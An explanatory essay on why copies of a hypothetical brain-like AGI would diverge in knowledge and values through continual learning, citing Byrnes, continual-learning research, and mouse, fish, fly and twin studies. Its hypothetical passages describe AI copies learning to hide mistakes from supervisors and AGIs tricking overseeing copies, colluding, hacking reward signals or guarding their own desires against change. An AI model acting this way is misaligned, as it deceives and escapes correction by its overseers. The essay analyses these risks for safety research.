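# How copies of one brain-like AGI diverge when they learn separately

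## What does it mean for copies of one brain-like AGI to learn separately?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do every kind of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns, and comes to want things, by the same principles as a brain. The researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term in this sense in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised in early 2026. Nobody has built such a system, so claims about it rest on argument, analogy with animals and people, or measurements of the rather different AI systems that exist today.

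On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI would keep learning while it worked, as a brain does, and its owner could copy it because it would be software. The copies would start out identical, but each would then learn from its own experience. What one copy learned in a hospital would not reach another in a shipping office unless someone passed it on.

### What the copies share

Byrnes splits the brain in two according to which parts learn from scratch. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, the third post of the series, he puts more than 90% of the human brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its output is useless; it might make the body twitch. It has billions or trillions of adjustable settings that start at random values, and experience gradually shapes them into something helpful. The counterparts in an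 AI system are its weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. (Most people take the brain's settings to be the strengths of its synapses, though Byrnes notes that this is controversial.)

The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome specifies in advance how it works. It controls some behaviour directly, such as a mouse running for cover when a dark shape expands overhead. It also sends training signals, especially reward, to the learning subsystem. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn, so two broadly similar learning algorithms acquire very different skills.

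In an AGI, programmers would write most of the steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where programmers could put any reward function, the rule that scores what happens to the agent and so drives its learning. He expects them to include a curiosity drive, at least early on, because a system that knows nothing needs some motivation to explore. He does not expect sympathy or guilt unless developers work out how human social instincts function and choose to add them. By default he expects drives unlike any animal's, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

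Values, in the sense used here, are learned dispositions to seek some outcomes and avoid others, and are distinct from the reward function. For example, a person's wish to get out of debt forms when innate drives act on learned concepts. The wish can't itself be innate, because no circuit in the brainstem contains the concept of debt. An AGI would store its values in its weights, along with its knowledge. Copies therefore keep the same reward function unless someone edits it, but anything that changes a copy's weights could in principle change its values.

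This assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, which not everyone accepts. Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea, as would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly endorses it. If the critics are right, a faithful imitation of the brain would have more built in from the start, and perhaps more that separate experience wouldn't change.

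### Learning with no release date

Learning and use are separate stages for today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez (2026) describes the sequence in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*: the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. To update the model, the developer repeats these steps.

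Byrnes claims that a brain-like AGI would have no such boundary. In his example, a system has learned that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and then reads that many studies find no job losses when the minimum wage goes up. These ideas conflict, because a wage is the price of labour. A capable system would work out a subtler view (perhaps that some employers had been holding wages down and could pay more without cutting staff) and build on it afterwards. A brain-like AGI could do this in the same way a month before release or a month after, because it would use the same algorithm and store the result in the same weights.

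An LLM needs two mechanisms to handle the clash. Training changes the weights if the clash appears in the training data, but if it appears in a customer's conversation, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change, which are the temporary signals that run through the network as it processes the text. Byrnes counts this in favour of continual learning, meaning lasting change from experience while a system is in use, because the designer then has to solve the problem only once.

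A reader of the series objected that brains also have two mechanisms. People who take a sedative such as Rohypnol can recall a name for a couple of minutes but form no lasting memory of it, which suggests that the brain holds memories in a temporary store and writes them into its synapses later, maybe during sleep. Byrnes replied that the hippocampus probably changes its synapses after a single experience while the rest of the cortex usually needs repetition, though he said he was very uncertain about the biochemistry. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that one algorithm does everything. It matters much less for copies, because a brain that consolidated its memories only at night would still keep changing its synapses throughout its working life.

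### One upbringing, a thousand jobs

Raising a person to skilled adulthood takes decades. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a machine that could then make 1,000 copies of that adult, and to send the copies to 1,000 different jobs, where each would need only some on-the-job training. LLM developers already profit from something similar. By Byrnes's figures, OpenAI spent $40 million training GPT-4 and could then run it for perhaps a few cents per page. The owner of a brain-like AGI would likewise pay for one long period of learning and spread the cost over as many copies as there was work for. To start a copy, the owner would need only a computer to run it and a saved state, which is a record of everything the system had learned up to some moment.

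Suppose, for illustration, that the upbringing takes 20 years of experience and each job takes another six months. A thousand workers who grew up separately would need 20,500 years of learning in total. A thousand copies would need 520: 20 years for the shared upbringing and 500 years on the job. Any two copies would still have about 98% of their experience in common, but 96% of the group's learning would happen after the copying, and so after any test that someone had run on the original.

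*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Patricia Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses *z* for a system's internal state, which includes its weights, its memories and whatever else it carries forward. The system's response to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*, *x*). After each exchange, an update rule produces a new *z* from the input, the response and the feedback. In a frozen system, *z* never changes. The 1,000 copies start with the same *z*, update rule and reward function, but their states diverge because the hospital and the shipping office supply different inputs. A copy's actions also affect which inputs it receives next, which can widen or close the gap between copies.

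Two copies can differ in state without differing in character, for example if one has memorised a customer's billing record. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such facts from a system's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). They want evaluators to study a system's trajectory, meaning how its capabilities and propensities change as it learns, as well as the system on the day of release.

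A group of copies can change in two ways, which can happen at once. Suppose the original AGI agrees to 2% of improper requests. If every copy agrees to 5% a year later, the group has undergone common drift, a change in the same direction in all of them. If the average is still 2% but some copies never agree and others agree to 10%, the spread has grown, meaning the amount by which copies differ from one another at a given time. Checking a single copy could reveal common drift, but measuring spread requires checking several.

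### Why build something that keeps changing?

Byrnes argues that continual learning is bad for safety, and that AGI is impossible without it or something that has similar effects. To explain the safety problem, he compares the AGI to a newly elected president who sincerely wants to serve the public and fears becoming corrupt. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account, or arrange regular meetings with a level-headed friend. These measures help a little, but the president still can't dictate what they will want next year. Similarly, an AGI might sincerely try to be helpful now, then spend six months reading, thinking and having new experiences. Byrnes claims that nobody knows how to be sure it won't turn bad in that time, though he doesn't predict that it will.

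He considers a remedy that copying makes possible, which is to keep the saved state, start it up from time to time, and let that earlier version veto what the later one does. He thinks this may be a good idea, but he sees two weaknesses. The later version might learn to trick the earlier one, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back.

The comparison with a politician shows only that such a failure is possible. Many people leave office as honest as they entered it, and one politician's example can't be used to estimate how often machines would fail. But an owner of 1,000 copies has more reason to worry, because each copy will develop differently, and a failure that is rare in any one copy could be likely in at least one of them.

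For the second half of the claim, Byrnes compares a mind without continual learning to a person with complete anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Such a person may be brilliant for an hour but cannot build on this month's lessons next month. He allows that some other design might serve the same purpose as continual learning, but he expects it to raise the same worry that a system that was safe at first may not stay safe. He also does not think developers could keep pausing the AGI to inspect it, because a less careful competitor would let its own AGI run at full speed.

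### How much today's products learn

Whether any existing system resembles the 1,000 copies depends on what changes when it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning above a frozen baseline.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | The baseline; rare as a complete product |
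| In-context | The text the model is working with | Until the session ends | Wide use |
| Stored memory | Notes, files or databases outside the model | Across sessions | Wide use |
| Changing weights | The system's own parameters | Across sessions | Mostly research, with a few specialised exceptions |

A chatbot that remembers a user's name a week later usually relies on notes added to its stored memory, while the model that reads them stays the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, compares such a chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

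The main obstacle to changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network learns something new, it tends to overwrite what it knew. Google researchers have tried to reduce this with Titans, which adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, and with Nested Learning, which combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The methods already look useful for tasks much narrower than a general agent's, such as predicting maintenance needs. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested them on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations and found cost-related indicators more than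 40% lower than with the alternatives.

The nearest commercial case is Cursor, which makes a code editor. It collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing has become markedly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also retrains its autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Both models learn quickly from use, but Cursor pools the lessons centrally and releases successive versions of each model, so its customers' copies do not diverge.

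Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general ones, and that spring Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changing a model's weights after release as a research topic. The same seems true in December, though developers disclose little about how often they update their models. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a late-2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Benjamin Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a model can improve this way by using a record of its earlier games, so these results don't show whether the models' weights changed.

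### Will advanced AI be brain-like at all?

Byrnes thinks that LLMs owe most of their ability to imitating human text, and that this will not get them to AGI. His test is whether a system could found a company and, over several years, grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. In early 2026 he judged that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short". He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time.

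Others doubt that a new kind of system is necessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that LLMs could transform the world even if they never learned continually. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models are getting better at writing notes for their future selves and at finding information in very long texts, and that these skills together may achieve much of what continual learning would. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for changing the weights may be closer than most people assume. Ou's board-game result fits Lambert's expectation better than the view that LLMs can't learn from practice, but ten games involve far less learning than years of running a company.

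Even if Byrnes is wrong about the route to AGI, 1,000 copies could still diverge, because LLM agents with separate memories could also grow apart. Most of what those agents learned would be in notes outside the model. A supervisor can read the notes and, as Barez points out, delete a harmful document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

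## Why would identical copies come to want different things?

Copies that do different jobs will come to know different things. According to Byrnes, they can also come to want different things, even though they start with the same weights and keep the same reward function. This is because an agent acts on a learned estimate of reward rather than directly on its reward function, and that estimate depends on what has happened to the agent.

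He calls the estimate the value function. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series (revised in January 2026), the reward function scores how things are actually going, while the value function rates plans that the agent has only imagined. The agent keeps thinking about a plan with a high estimate and will probably carry it out, but drops a plan with a low estimate and thinks of something else. Most of an AGI's values would therefore be in its value function.

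Experience also changes the world model, the agent's picture of how things work. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that run side by side, one for the world model and one for desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda improves someone's world model without changing their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. Two copies that want the same things can still act differently because they know different things. For example, a copy that learns which day the auditors come may be more careful that day.

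### Twenty hidden mistakes

Suppose that a copy sometimes has the chance to hide a mistake from its supervisor, and let *V* be its estimate of how good that is. Every time it hides one, it receives a reward *r* and applies this rule:

*V* becomes *V* + 0.1(*r* − *V*)

The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. This rule is a much simplified relative of temporal-difference learning, a family of algorithms that Byrnes thinks resembles the brain's method.

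In this example, the reward function gives +1 if the supervisor is satisfied afterwards and −1 if the supervisor is angry. Copy A works in an office with few checks, where 80% of its hidden mistakes stay hidden, so its average reward for hiding one is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6. Copy B's employer runs audits that find 80% of hidden mistakes, so B's average is −0.6. Both copies start with *V* = 0. After *n* hidden mistakes, A's estimate is on average 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 0.06 after one and about 0.53 after 20. B's estimate after 20 is about −0.53. A now leans towards hiding mistakes and B leans against it, although the same reward function scored them both.

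These figures are invented, and one number stands in for an enormous network. In a real system, what A learned would probably also change how it values other plans. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes suggests, as a rough model, that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its pieces. The value of the thought of a teddy bear on a bed, for example, depends on the values of teddy bears, fuzzy things and things on beds. If that's right, A would also give a higher score to hiding a budget overrun from a customer, even if it had never tried it, because that plan shares pieces with the ones that worked. Value also passes back from an event to whatever usually comes just before it. Someone who often sees a "like" after opening Twitter comes to enjoy opening Twitter, and A might similarly come to enjoy working without a log.

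A history of rewards can also fit more than one lesson. Byrnes points out that if every lie so far has been caught, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. B's audits leave a similar ambiguity, and the two possible lessons would lead B to act in opposite ways in an office with no audits. An agent can also blame the wrong cause. In Byrnes's example, a man becomes nervous around Jessa because he thinks she punched him, when it was her identical twin Tessa. Two copies with identical inputs and random choices would draw the same lesson, but slightly different days in the same office could lead them to different ones.

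### Common drift and spread

A and B have moved equally far in opposite directions, so their average is still zero, and an owner who tracked only the average would see no change. For a group of copies that all started at *V₀* and now have an average of *M*, the average squared change splits exactly into two parts:

average of (*Vᵢ* − *V₀*)² = (*M* − *V₀*)² + average of (*Vᵢ* − *M*)²

Here *Vᵢ* is copy *i*'s current estimate. The term (*M* − *V₀*)² measures common drift, and the last term, the variance around the average, measures spread.

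Even copies in the same office diverge a little through luck, because some copies' mistakes are discovered more often than others'. After 20 hidden mistakes each, the variance from luck is about 0.03. The table shows what to expect from a large group of copies, depending on how the owner divides them between the two offices.

| Where the copies work | Average *V* | Common drift (squared) | Spread (variance) | Total change |
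|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in A's office | +0.53 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Three quarters in A's, one quarter in B's | +0.26 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Half in each | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The total change is the same in every row. When all the copies are in A's office, nearly all of the change is common drift, and there would be no spread if every copy had the same luck. When half are in each office, there is no common drift and all of the change is spread.

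Copies with different jobs can still drift in the same direction. Byrnes argues that learning keeps pulling an agent's desires towards a closer fit with its reward function, including the function's mistakes. Suppose the function penalises only the rule-breaking that people detect. An AGI that gains by breaking small rules undetected will learn to see undetected rule-breaking as good in general. Every copy with the same flawed function would be pulled this way, whatever its job, so the copies could all agree with each other and all be untrustworthy.

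### How small differences could grow or persist

If two copies' estimates start 0.1 apart and the copies then receive the same rewards, each step of the rule in the example shrinks the gap by a tenth, leaving 12% of it after 20 steps. Mathematicians call such a rule contractive. A and B still disagree because their rewards differ, but the gap between their estimates stays, on average, below 1.2, the difference between their average rewards.

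Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a real continual learner might behave much less predictably. It might, for example, be chaotic, like the weather. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two states grows exponentially, at a rate described by numbers called Lyapunov exponents. Suppose the gap between two copies doubled every week. A gap of one millionth of a unit would grow to a full unit in about 20 weeks. Making the copies a thousand times more alike at the start would delay this by only about ten weeks.

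Randomness in the system wouldn't necessarily prevent this divergence, and reactions from the surroundings could reduce or increase it. A supervisor who trusts one copy slightly more may check its work slightly less, which changes what that copy learns next. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work that found chaos in very simple reinforcement learning (learning from reward) when the learner and its environment affected each other. We don't know whether a brain-like AGI would be chaotic. Exponential divergence in a single pair of copies could show that it was, but we couldn't rule out chaos by testing more pairs and finding no such divergence.

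Differences can also persist because a system has several attractors, which are states it settles into from a range of starting points. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns as attractors. The network's starting point determines which pattern it ends up with.

The example of the hidden mistakes works similarly if we add the realistic assumption that a copy hides a mistake only while its estimate is zero or higher. In A's office, one copy in five gets a reward of −1 on its first attempt, drops to *V* = −0.1 and never hides a mistake again. After the second attempt, 36% of the copies have stopped. Most of the others carry on, and their estimates climb towards +0.6. All these copies have the same office, reward function and starting state, so they differ only because of luck. The ones that stopped never learn that hiding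 mistakes is usually rewarded.

Chaos and multiple attractors don't have to occur together. The Lorenz system, a set of equations derived from a model of moving air, is chaotic but has only one attractor. A Hopfield network has many attractors without chaos, and an electronic circuit called Chua's circuit can have both. If copies behaved like the Lorenz system, they would differ at any moment, but over a long enough period they would all pass through much the same range of behaviour. With several attractors, one copy could stay different from the others permanently.

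An attractor could also protect a value. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A system has stored a goal if it contains a sentence expressing it. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself can't drift away from it. The system fully possesses the goal only if the goal is an attractor of the system's own dynamics and so re-forms after a disturbance. If the original AGI possessed honesty in this sense, every copy would return to honesty after a temporary disturbance, unless its job changed it so much that it settled into a different attractor.

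### Could the shared reward function hold values together?

Byrnes has made a good case that it could, though he was writing about people. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he rejects the idea that people generally learn their habits in childhood and then get stuck with them. Childhood accents and some phobias do last, but he thinks most people keep learning until they settle into whatever suits their own innate drives. As they move, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people, they try out many patterns of thought and behaviour, a process he calls "shaking the jar". Habits that made sense only in their parents' home tend to fall away.

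He thinks adults differ in personality largely because they inherit different innate reward functions. Copies of one AGI would all share the same one, so with enough disruption they should end up with similar values even if their first jobs were very different.

This argument holds only if each copy has varied experiences. Byrnes says that people learn what suits their drives around particular people, which is why someone may behave differently with family than with friends. A copy that spends ten years in one hospital gets very little variety. In the example, the shared reward function pulls A towards +0.6 and B towards −0.6 because the same act has different consequences in the two offices. If three quarters of each copy's hidden mistakes met the same level of auditing, this overlap in experience would reduce the long-run gap from 1.2 to 0.3.

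Moving B to A's office might not help, though. B would have to hide six mistakes there before its average estimate turned positive, and a copy that dislikes hiding mistakes has little reason to hide even one. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argued that the space of possible rewards is so large that a person who starts in one region might need more than a lifetime to reach another, even if nothing blocks the way.

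Copies might also keep wanting similar things because the original was already mature. In *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025), Byrnes notes that an adult has about 200,000 hours of experience and has certainly tried being dishonest, antisocial and vain. People keep the strategies they like and drop the others, but they can go their whole lives without trying unusual options, such as needlework or living in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana. Some defaults from upbringing also persist. Byrnes cites a 2012 finding by Hatemi and McDermott that upbringing has a strong effect on which political party adults identify with, but not on how liberal or conservative they are. By analogy, copies of an experienced original might still agree about lying but come to differ in their loyalties and hobbies.

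How much the upbringing counts depends on how quickly new lessons replace old ones. Under the rule in the example, only 12% of the inherited estimate is left after 20 encounters. Suppose instead that *V* were a plain average of every reward so far, and that the original had already hidden 1,000 mistakes for an average reward of zero. Another 20 rewards averaging +0.6 would then raise the estimate to only about 0.012. Nobody knows which rule a brain-like AGI would resemble more. Its designers might be able to choose, but a system that barely responded to new rewards would also be slow to correct a bad habit.

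People become more stable as they age. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2015) found that the stability of cognition levels off by about age ten, while the stability of personality takes about three decades. They measured how well people keep their rank relative to one another, so a change that everyone shared would not count as instability. They attributed the growing stability of personality entirely to environmental factors. Perhaps adults stay stable partly because their surroundings do, in which case sending 1,000 mature copies to 1,000 new jobs would remove some of what had kept the original stable.

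An AGI might also keep facing temptations that its upbringing never covered. Humans mostly face familiar temptations, but Byrnes expects an AGI to think of plans far outside its past experience, such as hacking into its own reward signal or killing its operator. Its value function would then estimate how good a new plan is by matching parts of it to old cases. If copies acquire their new abilities only after they separate, each copy's estimate will depend partly on what it has experienced in its own work.

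Even identical reward code might not give copies identical rewards. Byrnes believes that a reward function based only on outward behaviour would make a brain-like AGI badly misaligned, so he looks for one that also depends on what the agent is thinking, as human compassion does. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. But people partly learn whom to sympathise with. Someone who has always thought of bees as automatons may read a blog post and start to care about them. If one copy had read the post and another hadn't, the same code would make the thought of a dying hive unpleasant for only one of them. A shared reward function is therefore a weaker reason to expect copies to want the same things, especially if they are the kind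 of AGI that Byrnes would prefer people to build.

The computer scientist Ali Minai doubts that good initial settings would last. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he argues that any AGI would be a complex system in a complex environment, and that its values would emerge from the interaction between the two. He argues that a long life of learning could erase its "factory settings", either by diluting them or because the agent chose to abandon them. He thinks drives also change with learning and circumstances. His argument is general, and he doesn't say how fast the change would be or whether copies would change in the same direction.

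### What Byrnes's account leaves undecided

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes contrasts moral reflection with mathematics. A set of axioms fixes what follows from them, but when a person comes to like a certain way of thinking, that changes the rules for their next step of reflection. The outcome may therefore depend on the route they take, and the process might even go in circles. Byrnes is certain that the outcome depends on innate drives, and he thinks it probably also depends on life history, especially the ideas a person encounters. If so, copies of one AGI could end up with different values, though they should differ less than unrelated people do because they have the same innate drives.

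The account says little about how long this would take. One AI safety proposal has two copies of an AGI debate in front of a judge, in the hope that each will keep the other honest. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because the copies would presumably want the same thing and could work together to get it. He also suggests that one copy might think of a way to hack into the other during the debate. So he thinks a copy could have new ideas in that time, but he apparently doesn't expect its values to change.

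Byrnes's example of a longer period is an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, converts to panpsychism (the view that everything has some kind of mind) and stops valuing human lives above rocks. He calls this an ontological crisis, in which an agent rebuilds part of its world model and its old values no longer fit. The result would be spread if only one copy read the book, but could be common drift if the owner gave it to all of them. His account includes no estimate of how often this would happen.

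An owner might try to prevent such changes by letting the copies learn facts while switching off changes to their desires. Byrnes thinks switching off all changes to desires is too crude, though limiting some changes in some situations might help. A general switch-off would make the AGI less drawn to loopholes in the reward function, but the AGI would then depend heavily on whatever desires it had when the changes stopped, and it would still have to apply them to new concepts. If the owner switched off the changes at the moment of copying, all the copies would have the same desires, though a copy that became a panpsychist might still apply them differently. Waiting a year would preserve whatever differences had built up by then.

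An AGI might also try to keep its own desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or hack into itself and turn down its own learning rate. He considers this a very strong default, because an agent with a long-term project usually has reason to keep wanting it to succeed, but not inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades. Copies would tend to stay alike if the original was already guarding its desires, but if they started doing so only after a year at work, each might guard a different set.

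Byrnes is also unsure whether honesty can survive without occasional checks. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about it. The pessimist says that people's thinking and behavior deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, so pride in being honest must need some real experience of approval and getting caught. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that if people do need such checks, programmers might find a setting that removes the need. Byrnes lists a "value drift dilemma" among the problems he is still struggling with. If the pessimist is right, copy A could lose its honesty in an office where nobody checks, however carefully its developers raised the original.

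## What do clones and identical twins show?

Nobody can copy a brain, so the nearest biological evidence comes from animals and people with the same genes. Genes are roughly like an AGI's source code, because they specify innate drives and ways of learning but not what an individual learns. Clones and identical twins therefore show how far learners with the same code can diverge when they learn separately from the start of life.

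### Forty mice in one enclosure

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* is an annotated reprint of a study by Freund and colleagues (2013). They put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old and almost genetically identical, into one large enclosure for three months, where 20 antennas tracked each mouse's position by its radio tag. The researchers calculated each mouse's roaming entropy, which is high if the mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low if it keeps to a few places.

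The mice came to differ more in how widely they roamed. The variance of their scores rose 22-fold between the first quarter of the experiment and the last, though this figure exaggerates the change because the scores were running totals. A mouse that always roamed slightly more than its neighbour would be four times as far ahead after four periods. Variance depends on squared differences, so constant habits alone could raise it 16-fold. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later experiment that avoids this problem by using average scores, and the variance between its 38 mice still grew over 12 weeks. Fifteen of them kept roaming about as widely as before, while another 15 clearly roamed less.

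In the 2013 experiment, the mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variance in neuron growth. The correlation doesn't show which caused which.

Richer surroundings made genetically identical mice more varied in some traits but not in others. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment in female mice* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages.

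Competition may matter more than the richness of the environment. In *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency in male mice*, Zipple, Kuo and colleagues (2025) followed genetically identical mice living freely. WHCP (2025), a public radio station, reported their explanation: a male that happens to win a fight over food grows bigger, which helps him win the next one. The males soon split into those with access to resources and those without, while the females stayed similar to one another. By analogy, copies of an AGI that competed for customers or computing time might diverge faster than copies that didn't.

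### Fish that differ on their first day

Mice that live together influence each other, so these experiments can't show what would happen to animals living alone. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf studied the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. They separated some fish at birth and others after 7 or 28 days with siblings. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each of the 94 alone in a bare tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

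The experiment measured repeatability, the share of all the variation in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. The rest comes from the same individual acting differently on different occasions. Repeatability was 0.35 both in the fish isolated from birth and in those with a week of company, and 0.29 in those with four weeks. Company made no detectable difference, but the estimates were imprecise (the range for the isolated fish was 0.13 to 0.52), so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

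The fish's seven weeks apart may not have caused their differences. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for the first 70 days of their lives. These fish already differed consistently on day one, when the repeatability of their swimming speed was 0.65. The differences then widened, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth.

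*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) traced some of this to the mothers. Among 107 mollies, the mother's identity explained 66% of the variance in swimming speed, even though the mothers were also clones and had lived in similar conditions. It explained only 2% of the variance in how long a fish stayed near its refuge. The mothers' own behaviour didn't predict their offspring's, so the cause may be something like hormones or nutrients in the egg.

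Clonal fish are a limited guide to copies of an AGI because each fish has to grow its brain from genetic instructions, and chance affects the result before the fish has learned anything. Much of the variety among clonal fish may come from that process, which copies of an AGI would skip.

Gallagher and colleagues also raised about half of their fish in water that smelled of a predator. On average these fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to the refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water did. In the terms used for copies, the threat caused common drift without changing the spread. Putting every copy under the same pressure therefore may not make them more alike.

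Crickets provide some evidence against Bierbach and colleagues' suggestion that individuality might be an inevitable result of development. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, measured how far 238 crickets walked in an open arena. Repeatability was 0.41 in a genetically varied population and 0.15 in five inbred lines, and in three of those lines the lasting differences between individuals were close to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had collected the data for other purposes and tested the lines at different times of year. Still, animals with the same genes apparently don't always develop distinct characters.

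### What learning adds

The best test of learning itself comes from fruit flies. *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (Manna, Brea and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 5,632 adult flies from 88 genetic lines, with 64 nearly identical flies per line. Each fly walked freely in a Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. Half the flies received a mild shock in the green arm and could learn to avoid that arm. These flies spent 23.3% of their time there, compared with 29.9% for the unshocked flies.

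Genetically identical flies began the task in different arms by chance. A fly that started in the green arm got a shock immediately, while a fly that started in a blue arm got one only after it walked into the green arm. Learning made the effect of this chance difference last longer. The starting arm influenced many later decisions among flies that learned, but its effect soon faded among flies that received no shocks.

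However, the effect was small. The researchers built simulated flies that learned from shocks and compared several versions with real flies. In one version, all the flies in a line started with identical settings and then learned separately, much as copies of an AGI would, but this didn't reproduce the individual differences among real flies. The simulation fitted best when each fly also started with slightly different settings, as if its earlier life had shaped it. Removing learning worsened the fit less than removing either genetic differences or those individual starting differences. But the test lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show how much learning would add over months or years.

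### Twins and their values

None of these experiments measured anything like honesty or political loyalty, so for those traits we need studies of people. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues combined the results of 2,748 publications, covering virtually all twin studies published from 1958 to 2012. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, while fraternal twins come from two and are genetically no closer than other siblings.

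A correlation of 1 would mean that twins always match, and a correlation of 0 that they are no more alike than strangers. If *r* is the correlation, the typical difference between twins is √(1 − *r*) times that between two unrelated people in the same population. The typical difference here is the square root of the average squared difference. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Trait | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Identical twins' typical difference, compared with strangers' |
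|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 30% |
| Cognition | 0.65 | 0.37 | 59% |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 73% |
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 60% |

Identical twins who grew up together differ in their social values about 70% as much as strangers do. At first sight, this suggests that copies of an AGI might not keep the same values.

Twin researchers usually divide the variation in a trait among genes, the shared environment (whatever makes twins alike apart from their genes) and the non-shared environment. Identical twins have the first two in common, so the non-shared environment accounts for the rest, or 1 minus the correlation between twins (1 − *r*). For social values, this is 51%.

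Non-shared environment includes more than the different friends, teachers and jobs that its name suggests. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* uses roughly that narrower meaning, describing it as the part of the environment that depends on an individual's own actions. But *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains that it also includes mutations after conception, random changes in how genes are switched on and off, and measurement error. If a twin misreads a question or answers in a bad mood, the resulting difference counts as non-shared environment.

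Measurement error can be large. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled and opportunistic*, a Norwegian twin study, used a four-question scale of attitudes to immigration and foreign aid. The scale's reliability, judged by how well the answers agreed with one another, was 0.77. If the scales behind the social values in the table were equally reliable, dividing 0.49 by 0.77 would give a corrected correlation of 0.64, and the non-shared part would fall from 51% to 36%. This is only a rough illustration because, as Polderman and colleagues note, few twin studies report how much the same person's answers vary between two tests.

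Identical twins also tend to have similar political attitudes. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews research in which their scores on a conservatism scale correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. A study of twins raised apart estimated the heritability of conservatism (the share of variation due to genes) at 0.56. Growing up in separate homes seems to have made little difference, though the studies used different samples and the homes may have been similar.

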